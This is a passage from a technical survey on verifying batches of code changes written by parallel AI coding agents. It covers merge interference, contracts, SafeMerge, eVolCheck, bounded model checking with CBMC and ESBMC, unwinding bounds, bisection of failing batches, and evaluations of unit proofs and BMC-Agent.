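Agent A changes `pick` to mark the array as full after an input that is too large, so that the program stops storing values. This works with the old `append`, which checks `n` after calling `pick`. Agent B moves the call inside the test so that `append` doesn't call `pick` when the array is already full. This works with the old `pick`, which never changes `n`. In the merged program, `append(20)` finds that the array has room and calls `pick`, which sets `n` to 16. The program then writes to cell 16.

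Agent A's `pick` still returns a number from 0 to 7, so it meets the contract. Agent B's `append` passes when `pick` is replaced by a stub that returns such a number and does not change `n`. Both agents used the same unchanged contract, but it does not cover side effects. If it had an `assigns` clause that barred `pick` from modifying anything, agent A's version would fail. If agent A changed the clause to allow any value of `n` from 0 to 16, the old `append` would pass and agent B's would fail.

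In the price service with the cache, the rule that a cached price must equal the database price exists only in agent A's copy, because agent B's copy has no cache. A contract helps only if agent A states the rule as an obligation for every function that writes to the database, and somebody then checks agent B's bulk update against it.

### Earlier work on combining program versions

Programmers were merging separately edited versions of a program long before coding agents existed. In 1989, Horwitz, Prins and Reps published what they believed was the first formal account of the problem, *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*. They considered defining interference using contracts. If one version satisfies {P₁} A {Q₁} and the other {P₂} B {Q₂}, the merged program should satisfy both contracts. The versions interfere if P₁ and P₂ can hold together but Q₁ and Q₂ cannot. They set this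 definition aside because programmers rarely wrote such specifications and no algorithm can always construct a program that meets them.

Their working definition compares behaviour instead. Two versions interfere if, for some starting state, the original program and the two versions compute three different final values for the same variable. If the cell number counts as the variable, x = 8 is such a starting state for `pick` and `place`. The original program writes to cell 7, the version with agent A's change to cell 8, and the version with agent B's change to cell 14. The merged program writes to cell 16. Like the later criterion of Sousa and colleagues, this definition needs no stated safety property, so the two versions would still interfere under it if the array had 100 cells and the merged program were memory-safe.

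Horwitz and colleagues also wrote an algorithm to merge versions that do not interfere. It represents each program as a graph of dependences between statements, and uses the graph to find slices, the sets of statements that can affect a given value. It collects the slices that differ from the original in either version, adds those that the original and both versions share, and joins them into one graph. If joining them alters one of the changed slices, the algorithm reports interference. Otherwise it tries to turn the graph back into a program. If it succeeds, the merged program keeps every changed result and every result that the three programs have in common, for all starting states on which all three halt.

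The same method can check a revert. Suppose that, in the example with the halved index, the project merged agent B's change first and agent A's second, and a developer now wants to remove agent B's. The base is then the program with only agent B's change, and the two versions to combine are the original program and the program with both changes. For x = 16, these three programs write to cells 3, 7 and 8. Because all three values differ, the method reports interference. The reverted program would write to cell 16, past the end of the array.

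The 1989 algorithm handles only simple variables, assignments, conditionals and while-loops, so using it here would require inlining `pick` and treating the cell number as a plain variable. *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*, a later survey by Horwitz and Reps, extends the graphs to procedures and treats global variables as additional parameters. That makes side effects part of a function's interface, much as an `assigns` clause does.

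The algorithm also reports conflicts that do not exist. According to *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, this happens when one version changes how the program computes a value, but not the value itself, and the other version adds code that uses that value. In Horwitz and Reps' example, one version reorganises the calculation of a circle's area and the other adds a volume calculation that uses the area. A contract for the area would avoid this false alarm, because the new code would depend only on the contract.

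In 2004, McCamant and Ernst, in *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition*, turned to upgrades that replace several components at once. Their tool watches test runs and records two kinds of facts about each component: how its outputs depend on its inputs, and what it receives from the rest of the system. It approves an upgrade only if a theorem prover can show that the behaviour of the new combination implies what each component has received so far. In one of their examples, a function adds 1 to its argument, and its caller passes only even numbers. The caller therefore expects a result that is odd and exactly 1 larger than the argument. The condition for the caller is then, in simplified form,

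```
(argument is even) ∧ (result = argument + 1)  ⇒  (result = argument + 1) ∧ (result is odd)
```

A new version that adds 3 would fail this condition. A version that adds 1 to even numbers but returns 0 for odd ones would pass, although it would break a contract requiring it to add 1 to every argument. The new code therefore has to work only for the ways its callers use it. For agent B's `place`, the recorded expectation would be a number from 0 to 7. Agent A's `pick` can return 15, so the proof would fail and the tool would give a warning.

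McCamant and Ernst proved the method sound for upgrading a single component without visible side effects. For several simultaneous upgrades, which correspond to a batch, they only outlined a proof. The method also excludes recursion between components, and its results are only as reliable as the recorded facts. For example, if no test called `pick` with a number above 5, the tool might record an upper limit of 5.

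Sousa and colleagues return to comparing behaviour, but they verify an existing merge instead of constructing one. Their tool, SafeMerge, takes the original program, the two edited versions and the merged program, and splits them into the code that all four share and "holes" where they differ. It treats each shared part as an unknown function of the variables it depends on, which is enough to establish that equal inputs give equal outputs. For the holes, it builds and precisely analyses small programs that run the four variants side by side. Limiting the precise analysis to the holes saves work when the edits are small and the surrounding code is large.

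The tool compares outputs one by one, so it does not need the cell number as a separate variable. Suppose the array starts with zeros and its final contents are the output. For x = 8, agent A's version puts a 1 in cell 8, where the original leaves a 0, so the merged program must put a 1 there too. Agent B's version creates the same requirement for cell 14. The merged program writes only to cell 16, so it meets neither requirement.

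SafeMerge can also accept merges that a text-based tool cannot produce. If one developer fixes a faulty `if` by swapping its two branches and another fixes it by reversing its condition, the text conflicts, but either version alone is a correct merge. However, the criterion rejects some safe merges, such as the pair with the halved index. It also rejects merging any two of the raised limits in the three-function program, because their effects on the cell number add up.

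Sousa and colleagues tested SafeMerge on 52 merges from GitHub projects. It verified 75% of them and found eleven real violations of the criterion, including some that a text-based merge tool had not detected.

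## Checking the combined program with bounded model checking

If a project's functions have no contracts, developers can still check a batch of changes by putting them all into one formula. This was possible by hand for `pick` and `place`. In a larger program, a tool has to select which functions to include in the formula and how many iterations of each loop to check. If the check fails, someone has to work out which changes caused the failure.

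### From a batch to a formula

In outline, a joint check works as follows. `start` is the function where the checked executions begin.

```
joint_check(base, batch, start, bound):
    program  = base with every change in the batch applied
    graph    = call graph of program
    changed  = functions whose code differs between base and program
    affected = changed, plus every function that can reach one of them through calls
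    inline every function below start that is in affected
    stub every other function below start, using its contract
    formula  = executions of start up to bound  AND  some safety property is false
    if the solver finds a solution: return it as a counterexample
    otherwise: return "no violation within the bound"
```

In the program with three functions, `changed` contains `f`, `g` and `h`. `affected` contains those three and `put`, which calls them. The helper `clamp` hasn't changed, so a stub that returns a number from 0 to m can replace it. The resulting formula contains all three new functions, so the solver can find the violation.

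Replacing an unchanged function with a stub can hide a change if the function lies between a changed function and the property. Suppose `put` called an unchanged function `offset`, which added `f(x)` and `g(y)`. The old contract of `offset` might limit its result to at most 6, although the new `f` and `g` can add up to 12. A stub built from that contract would hide both changes. The algorithm avoids this by also inlining `offset`, because `offset` can reach a changed function.

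Comparing source text is the simplest way to find the changed functions, but it flags a function even if an agent has only edited a comment. Sery, Fedyukovich and Sharygina's tool eVolCheck, described in *Incremental Upgrade Checking by Means of Interpolation-based Function Summaries*, translates both versions into simple instructions and compares those, so it doesn't flag some edits that only reorganise the code. It pairs old and new functions by name, parameter types and return type, so a function with an extra parameter counts as new.

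Starting at the program's main function covers everything, but the formula may be too large to solve. A tool can instead start at a function lower in the call graph, such as `put`, and allow every input that its precondition permits. The tool then has to check the postcondition of `put` too. If the postcondition still holds, earlier checks of the functions above `put` remain valid, provided they relied only on its contract.

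Sun and colleagues' BMC-Agent already does much of this work, though for one function at a time. A language-model agent reads the callees and inlines those that a contract would describe too loosely, such as a small accessor whose stub could return anything. If the solver runs out of time or memory, BMC-Agent may retry with a stub in place of an inlined function. In a joint check, the retry would have to keep the changed functions inlined, or replace them only with contracts that their new code has passed.

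A counterexample from a check that starts below the main function may use inputs that no caller can supply. BMC-Agent tests this by moving up the call graph and using the solver to check whether each caller can pass those values. It checks each call separately, so calls that are each possible may never occur together in one run. An agent therefore also writes a small program that calls the function at the top of the chain, and BMC-Agent runs it to see whether the fault occurs. For a batch of changes, all of these steps must use the merged code, because a replay in one agent's worktree could fail to reproduce a real violation.

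### A violation that needs a ninth pass

Loops add a difficulty that `pick` and `place` did not have. In the next program, `run` adds `step()` to a total up to `n` times, and the total must not exceed 16:

```c
int step(void) { return 1; }        /* agent A: return 2; */

void run(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    if (n > 8) n = 8;               /* agent B: if (n > 10) n = 10; */
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
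        total = total + step();
    assert(total <= 16);
}
```

| `step` | Cap on `n` | Highest total | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| old (1) | old (8) | 8 | yes |
| agent A's (2) | old (8) | 16 | yes |
| old (1) | agent B's (10) | 10 | yes |
| agent A's (2) | agent B's (10) | 20 | no |

In the merged program, the total is 16 after eight loop iterations and 18 after the ninth. Suppose the project runs the joint check with an unwinding bound of 8, which was enough for the old cap. The unwound program contains eight copies of the loop body, and for n = 9 the condition `i < n` still holds after the eighth copy. If the checker discards that execution, only executions with up to eight iterations remain, and none of them has a total above 16. The check then reports no violation, even though it covers both agents' code.

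An *unwinding assertion*, here `assert(!(i < n))`, prevents this. The tool places this extra check after the last copy of the loop body. The check fails for n = 9, which shows that the bound is too low but not that the total is too high. With a bound of 10, the solver can find the violation and return n = 9 with a total of 18, or n = 10 with a total of 20. Once all unwinding assertions hold, no execution of these loops is longer than the ones the solver has examined.

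According to the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, CBMC's unwinding limit also counts the final test of the loop condition, so a loop of 100 passes needs a limit of 101. The old `run` therefore needs a limit of 9 and the merged one a limit of 11. The manual also describes an option for partial loops, which lets an execution leave the loop after the last copy and continue with the code below. With eight copies, that would not help here, because the execution with n = 9 would leave with a total of 16 and satisfy the assertion. The option could also cause a false alarm. If the next line asserted `total == 2 * n`, the checker would compare 16 with 18 and report a failure.

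CBMC users once had to request unwinding assertions, which fail when the limit on loop iterations is too low. The tutorial *CBMC as debugging*, from model-checking, has a loop that keeps doubling a size and never ends once the size is 0. With a limit of 4, CBMC reports a successful verification, and the tutorial recommends adding unwinding assertions to every run. Since version 6.0, CBMC has generated them by default, according to its Debian manual page. The same version added an option to turn them off, according to a copy of the changelog at Arch Linux. A plain run of current CBMC on the merged program therefore fails if the limit is too low. With the assertions turned off, the run passes, although CBMC warns users who set a limit without them, according to the CProver manual.

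Anyone reading someone else's results needs to know which of these settings were used. *Decalage* (2026), a study of code written by small language models, ran ESBMC with a bound of 8 and a limit of 30 seconds per function. It calls a function "verified" if ESBMC found no violation within those limits, and states that this does not mean the function is safe.

In this example, agent B would have noticed the low bound in its own worktree, where the loop already makes ten passes. But a merged program can need a higher bound than any of the worktrees. If a loop runs `rows() * cols()` times and two agents each raise a different factor from 3 to 4, the loop makes 12 passes in each worktree and 16 in the merged program.

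For a loop with no upper limit, such as a server that handles requests until someone stops it, no bound is high enough. ESBMC can try *k-induction* instead, which Dantas and colleagues list among the main differences between it and CBMC. The tool checks the first k steps as usual, then tries to show that after any k safe steps in a row, the next step is also safe. If both parts succeed, the property holds in executions of every length. The second part often needs an additional fact about the program. For the old `run`, one useful fact is that `total` equals `i` after every pass, but agent A's `step` makes that false. Such facts need rechecking with the batch, just as contracts do.

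### Why the formula grows, and how to reuse earlier results

Inlining copies a function's code into the formula at every call. With a bound of 10, the formula for `run` contains ten copies of `step`. If `step` had its own loop of ten passes, the formula would contain a hundred copies of that loop's body. If each function in a chain calls the next one twice, the number of copies doubles at every level and passes a million after twenty levels.

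A solver that runs out of time on such a formula usually gives no information about the parts it has dealt with. *An incremental approach to scope-bounded checking using a lightweight formal method* (Shao, Khurshid and Perry) reduces this problem by splitting the program. The method picks a statement and builds one smaller program from the paths that go through it and another from the paths that avoid it. It can split each of these again. The whole program has a counterexample exactly when at least one part has one. If the solver can't finish one part, the results for the others are still useful.

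Most of a program stays the same from one batch to the next, so a tool can also save work by keeping results. Sery and colleagues keep a *function summary* for each function, a formula that allows everything the function can do within the bound and possibly more. A summary resembles a postcondition, but nobody has to write it, because the tool extracts it from the solver's proof that the program is safe. It divides the formula for the safe program into two parts. Part A is the function with everything it calls, and part B is the rest of the program together with the negated safety property. A and B have no common solution. A *Craig interpolant* is a formula I with three properties:

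- A implies I.
- I and B have no common solution.
- I uses only variables that A and B share.

The first property means that I is true of everything the function does, and the second means that I is strong enough to guarantee that the rest of the program is safe. For the old `pick` and `place`, both "r is between 0 and 7" and "r is between 0 and 15" meet these conditions, because the old `place` is safe with either. The solver's proof determines which one the tool gets.

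When a new version arrives, eVolCheck works upwards from the bottom of the call graph. For each changed function, it uses the solver to check whether the new code can do anything that the old summary excludes. If the code cannot, the summary is still valid and this change doesn't require checking the callers. If the code can, the tool checks the caller next. A new function has no summary, so the tool goes straight to its caller. If the check fails even for the main function, the violation is real. Otherwise, the tool computes new summaries to replace those that failed.

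The algorithm accepts any number of changed functions, so it can check several agents' changes together. In the array example, `place` is the main function and the stored summary of `pick` is "0 to 15". Agent A's `pick` satisfies the summary. Agent B's `place` then fails, because the summary allows r = 8, for which `place` writes to cell 16. This counterexample could come from a loose summary, so the tool replaces the summary with the real code of the new `pick` and solves again. The violation remains, and the tool reports it. If the stored summary had been "0 to 7", the new `pick` would have failed first, and the tool would have reached the same result one step later.

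Running eVolCheck separately in the two worktrees would miss the violation, because each run would start from the old program's summaries, find one changed function and succeed. The runs would also have to share a loop bound. Sery and colleagues treat a function as changed if the bound of one of its loops increases, because the old summary covers only the shorter executions.

*SMT-based verification of program changes through summary repair* (Asadi, Blicha and colleagues, 2023) describes UpProver, a later tool designed to keep more of the old summaries by repairing those that fail. It expresses summaries in a form that an SMT solver can use directly. If the summary of `pick` were "r ≥ 0 and r ≤ 7", agent A's version would violate only "r ≤ 7", so UpProver would drop that condition and keep "r ≥ 0". It can then strengthen the weakened summary by computing a new interpolant. For the old `place`,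 this might restore an upper limit of 15.

The time saved depends on where the changes are. In one test program in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026), a single function took most of the verification time, and reuse was extremely fast only when that function was left unchanged. A batch of changes from many agents is more likely to change such a function than a single change is.

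Another way to shrink the joint check is to prove that a change makes no difference. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, compare a new version with the old one instead of with a specification. They argue that this can be easier in practice, partly because nobody has to state what the program should do. The usual criterion is *partial equivalence*, which requires both versions to return the same output for the same input whenever both terminate. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, show how to turn the question into an ordinary check:

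```c
main() {
    i = non_det();
    assert(f1(i) == f2(i));
}
```

The RVT tool starts with the functions at the bottom of both call graphs. Once it has proved two versions of a function equal, it replaces every call to either version with the same *uninterpreted function*, which is only assumed to give equal outputs for equal inputs. RVT also turns loops into recursive functions and replaces the recursive calls in the same way. The remaining program has no loops or recursion, so CBMC can check it completely.

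If an agent rewrites `clamp` to run faster and RVT proves the two versions equal, the joint check can treat `clamp` as unchanged. Agent A's `pick` differs from the old one at x = 8, so it stays in the check. The comparison has to include global variables, because in the `append` example agent A's `pick` returns the same numbers as before but also sets `n` to 16. Partial equivalence also permits endless recursion. When the merged `pick` and `slot` call each other forever, `pick` never returns, so its output can never differ from the old version's.

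RVT cannot always prove that two equivalent functions are equivalent. Its basic method requires both versions to make their recursive calls with the same inputs. Sayedoff and Strichman extend it to some functions whose calls don't match, including two versions of the Fibonacci sequence, by expanding some of the calls first. Expansion doesn't help if one version adds up an array from the front and the other from the back. If a proof fails, only time is lost, because the function stays in the joint check. Sery and colleagues object, more practically, that most new versions are meant to behave differently, so users would get many reports about intended changes. For a batch, equivalence checking is therefore more useful as a filter before the joint check than as a replacement for it.

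### When the joint check fails

If a batch of ten changes fails, any of its 1,023 non-empty subsets might be the cause, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. Checking every subset would take about 85 hours at five minutes each.

The counterexample often narrows down which changes could have caused the violation. If its trace contains no stubs and never enters the function that an agent changed, the same inputs cause the same violation without that agent's change.

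*Bisection* narrows the search further. Suppose the changes are numbered from 1 to 10, and changes 3 and 8 are unsafe together while everything else is harmless. The old program is safe and the full batch is not, so adding the changes in order must make the program unsafe at some point. The first five changes pass, the first seven pass, and the first eight fail. Adding change 8 therefore makes the program unsafe, but possibly only in combination with an earlier change. The search continues through the earlier changes with change 8 always included. Change 8 fails with changes 1 to 3 but passes with change 1 and with changes 1 and 2, which leaves change 3. A last check confirms that changes 3 and 8 fail without the others. The search takes seven checks after the full batch fails.

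The result is a *minimal failing set*, a set of changes that violates the property although every smaller subset is safe. For the three raised limits, it contains all three changes. A simpler way to look for such a set is to remove one change at a time and leave it out if the check still fails. Delta debugging, a common technique for shrinking failing inputs, speeds this up by trying to remove large groups first.

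These methods work best if adding changes can never make an unsafe program safe, but some code changes do. In the pair where agent A clamps to 0..31 and agent B halves the index, the two changes are safe together, but A's is unsafe alone. Suppose a third agent, C, has made a change that breaks an assertion elsewhere in the program, but only in combination with B's. The batch of three fails. If the search removes B's change first, the check still fails, now because A's clamp lets `place` write past the array. The search leaves B's change out, removes C's with the same result, and reports A's as the cause, although the original failure came only from B's and C's changes.

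To avoid this mistake, the search should compare the violated properties and leave out a change only if the *same* assertion still fails without it. It then correctly keeps B and C and removes A.

The example also shows why the project has to check the remaining changes again before merging them. Dropping C leaves A and B, which are safe together. Dropping B also resolves the conflict between B and C, but A's clamp is unsafe without B's halved index. The minimal failing set contains both B and C, so it does not show which one is safe to drop. A batch may also contain several failing sets, and one counterexample exposes only one of them.

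The agents can also repair a change instead of dropping it. eVolCheck compares a repaired version with the last correct version of the program rather than with the faulty one, so it can still use the summaries from before the failure.

### Choosing which changes to check together

If the changes in a batch fall into unrelated groups, several small joint checks can replace a large one. In a first grouping based on the call graph, two changes belong together if one changed function can reach the other, or if some function can reach both. The second condition groups `f`, `g` and `h`, which never call each other but can all be reached from `put`. Without a limit, this condition would group nearly all changes, because the main function can reach nearly all code. A tool can stop searching up the call graph when it finds a caller whose contract still holds with the new code below it.

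Functions can be connected through shared data as well as through calls. In the price service, the update function and the bulk update do not call each other, but both write to the database that the cache copies. Grouping functions by calls alone could separate these two.

Agents can also declare in advance which code they will work on. In *Claim Plane*, each agent names the version of the code it starts from, the files, functions or line ranges it will read or change, and those it may need later. A program that doesn't use a language model compares the declaration with those of the other active agents. It then lets the work proceed in parallel, makes one agent wait, or refuses the request. Before an agent edits something it listed only as a possible need, the program repeats the comparison. When one agent changes something that another declared as a dependency, the second agent's work counts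 as stale until someone revises it.

How much this helps with `pick` and `place` depends on what agent B declares. If B declares that its new `place` relies on `pick`, agent A's change makes B's work stale and triggers a second look. If B declares only the lines it will edit, the two declarations do not overlap, and both agents proceed. Claim Plane strictly enforces the declared boundaries, but it cannot detect when a declaration omits something the agent relied on but did not edit. Its trial was also tiny, with six pairs of tasks and one run per pair. With all declared edits reserved from the start, all six pairs passed, but the system had made every pair run in sequence. Running every pair in sequence without declarations gave four passes, and the difference could easily be chance.

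Recording what agents actually do avoids relying on declarations. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) defines a task's *footprint* as all the state it reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Since nobody can know in advance what an agent will read, the paper suggests recording everything that reaches the agent through its instructions and tools.

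Mraz and colleagues' main example comes from the web framework Django. One agent removed an outdated argument from the `Signal` class and deleted the attribute that stored it. Other agents then updated the code that uses `Signal`, including a package whose debugging code reads the deleted attribute. The agent working on that package started after the first had finished, so the order was right, but nobody had recorded that the package depended on the attribute. The failure appeared only in the final tests. When Mraz and colleagues gave a failed plan back to the planning agent to find the missing dependencies, the repaired plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks one by one.

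Footprints have to include reads because of *write skew*, the database term for two actions that are each valid for the state they read but invalid together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) credits the term to Berenson and colleagues and gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each checks that the budget covers its own spending, and together they spend $105,000.

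The changes to `pick` and `place` have the same structure. Each agent relied on the old version of the function that the other was changing, and the 16 cells are the shared budget. Comparing only the agents' writes reveals no overlap, and git doesn't detect one either. Comparing their footprints does reveal an overlap if the record shows that agent B read `pick` or agent A read `place`.

Comparing footprints in pairs can still miss a larger group of interacting changes. If the agents that raised the limits in `f`, `g` and `h` each read only their own function and `put`, no agent wrote anything that another read. The call graph connects these changes because all three functions call `put`. For the price service, the call graph may show no connection, but a record of database reads and writes does. A tool therefore needs both kinds of information to split a batch safely.

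Sterling's remedy is a "meta-agent" that sees the whole state and accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. It would accept the first payment and reject the second. For code, this means checking each change against a program that already contains the accepted changes, as merge queues do. Agent A's `pick` would be accepted, and agent B's `place` would then fail when checked with it. The changes don't need to be grouped, but which change fails depends on the order, and so does whether a safe pair is accepted, as with the clamp to 0..31.

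## Experiments with function-by-function and whole-program checkers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses a bounded model checker to check the same batch of agent-written changes both function by function and jointly, so there are no measurements of how many inter-agent violations the isolated checks would miss, how many false alarms they would raise, or how much longer the joint check would take. Some experiments compare changes alone and together, but they use tests, scores or a different formal criterion. Others run function-level checks on large programs whose code doesn't change during the experiment.

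### Changes checked alone and together

Xia and colleagues count only the tests that pass on each patch alone but fail when both patches are applied. The same rule would work for a verifier that checks safety properties instead of tests.

Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, use a score instead. Their example is a program that should apply a discount exactly once and also has an unrelated fault in its receipts. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module, another adds it to the checkout module, and a third repairs the receipts. The score to minimise is

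```
2(1 − x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)
```

where each x is 1 if the program contains the corresponding edit and 0 otherwise. The score starts at 3. Alone, each discount edit lowers it by 2 and the receipt edit lowers it by 1. With all three edits in place, the program applies the discount twice and the score is 2, so edits that promised a total gain of 5 deliver a gain of 1. Leaving out either discount edit brings the score down to 0.

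The proposed remedy is a graph that connects two modules if some part of the score depends on both. Edits to unconnected modules can't interfere, so their gains add up. If k colours are enough to give connected modules different colours, merging only the edits to modules of the best colour keeps at least 1/k of the summed gains. Two colours are enough here, which guarantees a gain of 2.5, and the best colour achieves 3. In code-repair experiments, this kind of merging succeeded in cases where merging every edit failed because of conflicts. The graph must include every connection, because a missing one can make two interacting edits look compatible. A better score is also not enough to guarantee a safety property, because a merged program can fail fewer checks than before and still fail one.

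SafeMerge, the nearest formal counterpart, compares a merged program's outputs with those of the original and both edited versions. Sousa and colleagues searched nine Java projects and found 1,998 cases in which both sides of a merge had modified the same source file. In 235 of them, both sides had edited the same method and the merged method differed from all three earlier versions. Removing methods that had no side effects or used features SafeMerge can't handle left the 52 merges mentioned earlier. SafeMerge found eleven real violations in these and raised two false alarms, taking half a second per merge on average.

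Not all of the eleven real violations are bugs. In eight of them, the two edits conflicted as text, so a developer probably resolved the merge by hand and may have dropped one side's work on purpose. In one of these eight, both developers loosened the same condition in different ways, and the merge kept only one of the two versions. The other three violations came from merges that a text-based tool produced without reporting a conflict.

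These results provide little evidence about callers and callees, because in all 52 merges two people had edited the same method. SafeMerge also analyses only the class that contains that method. Its verdict holds only if methods in other classes have not changed, so if `pick` and `place` were in different classes, a change to `pick` would break the assumption behind the check of `place`. The timing results are more useful for batches. On an 800-line program with 32 edits, SafeMerge finished in about 10 seconds, while a variant that analysed the four complete versions side by side ran out of time.

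Some checkers for AI-generated code avoid the problem of function calls by not supporting them. Untila (2026), in *Emergent Formal Verification*, tested a tool called substrate-guard on 135 cases, 50 of them Python functions, and classified every case correctly. But the tool's code checker does not support loops, strings, lists or external calls. It could not check `place`, which calls `pick`, so the perfect score does not measure how well the tool detects violations across functions.

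### Unit proofs and 89 known defects

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on checks that do handle calls. It is a much larger study than the group's work on 11 FreeRTOS vulnerabilities. The researchers wrote unit proofs for 73 pieces of code in four embedded operating systems (FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT) and tested whether CBMC could find 89 known memory-safety defects with them. Each piece consisted of an entry function and the functions it reaches in the same source file. Functions in other files had no body unless the researchers added a model or included the file.

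They built each proof in steps, guided by the errors CBMC reported. The first version only allocated the inputs and called the entry function, with every loop bound set to 1. They then raised the bounds until the check covered every reachable line. When CBMC reported an error that came from something unknown, such as an input or a missing function, they added an assumption just strong enough to remove it. A proof was complete when it finished running, covered the code and left no unexplained errors.

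In a simplified example, a function copies `len` bytes into a buffer inside a structure, which it gets by calling `get_current_ctx()` from another file. CBMC first reports that the returned pointer may be null, so the proof replaces the missing function with a model that always returns a valid structure. CBMC can also report that `len` may exceed the size of the buffer, and the assumption `len <= CONSTANT` removes that report. The function now passes, but the proof covers only callers that respect the limit. The authors looked for callers that might not by reading code, and relied on experience and intuition to choose which assumptions to examine. If another agent later adds a caller that passes a longer input, the proof will still pass.

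To test the proofs fairly, one author chose the functions and restored their old defects, usually by removing the validation that had fixed them. The other authors wrote the proofs without knowing what the defects were, but they knew that each function had once been faulty, which may have made them more persistent.

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| found by the original proof | 66 |
| found after raising a loop or string bound | 5 |
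| found after including another source file | 3 |
| missed: out of memory after including another file | 6 |
| missed: out of memory before the defect went in | 4 |
| missed for other reasons | 5 |

The original proofs missed 23 defects, nine of which required code from another file to check. Including that file exposed three of the nine, but CBMC ran out of memory on the other six, on a machine with 188 GB. A larger check is therefore the right way to find a violation that spans functions, but it may not finish.

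The five misses from low bounds occurred because the authors raised a bound only when some line had not yet run. A line that copies one character of a string runs on the first pass but may not write outside the buffer until many passes later. One defect needed a string of 32 characters, but the default limit was 20. Full coverage would not have revealed the violation in `run` either, because the ninth pass executes the same line as the first eight.

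In the study, 105 of the engineers' 113 models of other functions described only the return value, and 86 of those needed nothing beyond its type, typically a valid pointer. Such loose models help when several functions change at once, because they already allow many return values that a new version might produce. But they leave out side effects, such as the change to `n` that caused the violation in `append`.

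Coverage turned out to be a good test for assumptions that are too strong. Amusuo and colleagues compared eight of their proofs with those that FreeRTOS engineers had written for the same code. One of the engineers' proofs covered only 10.76% of the code, because an assumption had fixed the packet length at an invalid value. Similarly, if agent A added the precondition that x is at most 7 to its new `pick`, the coverage report would show that the line that returns 15 never runs.

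The median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and the work also uncovered 19 new defects. Short run times make it practical to repeat the checks at every merge. The size of the logical formula explained about 85% of the variation in run time, while program size explained only about 3%. The number of changed lines in a batch is therefore unlikely to predict how long a joint check will take.

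Each restored defect resembles a single bad change in which someone removes a check and the proof for that code runs again. The 74% success rate is a reasonable first estimate of how often a careful unit proof catches such a change in embedded C code. It does not apply to inter-agent violations, because neither function in those contains a fault that its own proof could detect. The nine defects that needed a second file are closer to inter-agent violations, although only one side had changed in each.

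### BMC-Agent and whole-program checkers

Finding suitable assumptions took more time than any other part of unit proofing. Amusuo and colleagues tried using language models to find them, but the models did this poorly. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent around newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and made CBMC the default checker for C.

BMC-Agent infers contracts for all functions, starting with callees, before it checks any of them. To infer each contract, a language model reads the function's body and a limited number of the calls to it. It needs the calls because a contract inferred from the body alone could specify a bug as intended behaviour. When the body and the calls suggest different contracts, the model can look up more calls and revise its proposal.

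CBMC then checks each function, with some callees inlined and others replaced by stubs. BMC-Agent tests any counterexample against the real callees, the callers and a compiled program. Finally, a language model does a "realism audit", looking for conditions that could not occur in the deployed system, such as an impossible hardware state.

A counterexample that fails one of these tests may lead to a stricter contract, but only if the solver finds no observed caller or real callee that violates the new condition. On VibeOS, a mostly AI-written operating system, BMC-Agent ran 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 proposed conditions.

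VibeOS also shows how much filtering function-level checks need. For 600 functions, CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. It then reported 43 possible defects, and the authors confirmed 21 of them by reading the code. The runs took 14.1 hours, or about 85 seconds per function, and cost an estimated 15 cents per function.

Sun and colleagues also compared BMC-Agent with three established checkers that check the whole program at once. CPAchecker, the only one not already introduced, starts with a rough model of the program and adds detail when a counterexample turns out to be false. The first set of tasks came from a small Amazon library and had 20 safe programs and seven with a bug. The second had 29 Linux driver programs, all of which could reach an error.

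| Checker | Safe programs proved (of 20) | False alarms | Library bugs found (of 7) | Driver errors found (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| BMC-Agent with ESBMC | 13 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| CBMC alone | 18 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| ESBMC alone | 13 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 5 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

On the library, BMC-Agent with CBMC gave the same results as CBMC alone. BMC-Agent had inlined every function that the checks could reach, so both tools solved practically the same formula. When a joint check is small enough, splitting it up should bring no benefit.

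The drivers are much larger, at up to 1.74 MB of C code each. CBMC alone found ten errors and left the other 19 programs undecided. BMC-Agent, using the same solver, found those ten errors and eight more. ESBMC declared one faulty driver safe. In large programs, checks of single functions can therefore find errors that a whole-program check does not reach, provided that a tool traces each counterexample back to real callers. The driver tasks can't show how many false alarms this approach causes, because every program in the set has an error.

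It is less clear which parts of BMC-Agent produce the improvement. Sun and colleagues removed three parts in turn and ran the system on 47 VibeOS functions that contained 11 of the confirmed defects.

| Version of BMC-Agent | Reports | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 26 | 11 |
| no replay in a compiled program | 18 | 7 |
| no realism audit | 11 | 1 |
| fixed checker settings | 6 | 2 |

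The system reported less when it had fewer filters. At least for the realism audit, this may be because the system also uses the audit's verdicts to repair contracts, and a better contract can expose a different counterexample. The last row combines several changes, because the fixed settings replaced both the choice of safety checks and the choice of which functions to inline. Nobody removed the step that puts real callees back or the step that traces inputs to callers, although these steps would matter most for a batch, where the code of other functions may have changed.

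By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 fixes based on the tool's findings, and the authors had confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects. However, these results all come from checking one version of a program at a time. Sun and colleagues point out that a check of internal callers doesn't cover outside code that calls the same function. When agents work in parallel, such a check also misses callers in another agent's worktree until the merge.

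BMC-Agent also stores the contracts it has tightened and reloads them in later runs. This saves work on unchanged code, but for a batch of changes the stored contracts would have to be rechecked like any other inferred contract.

### One agent for each function

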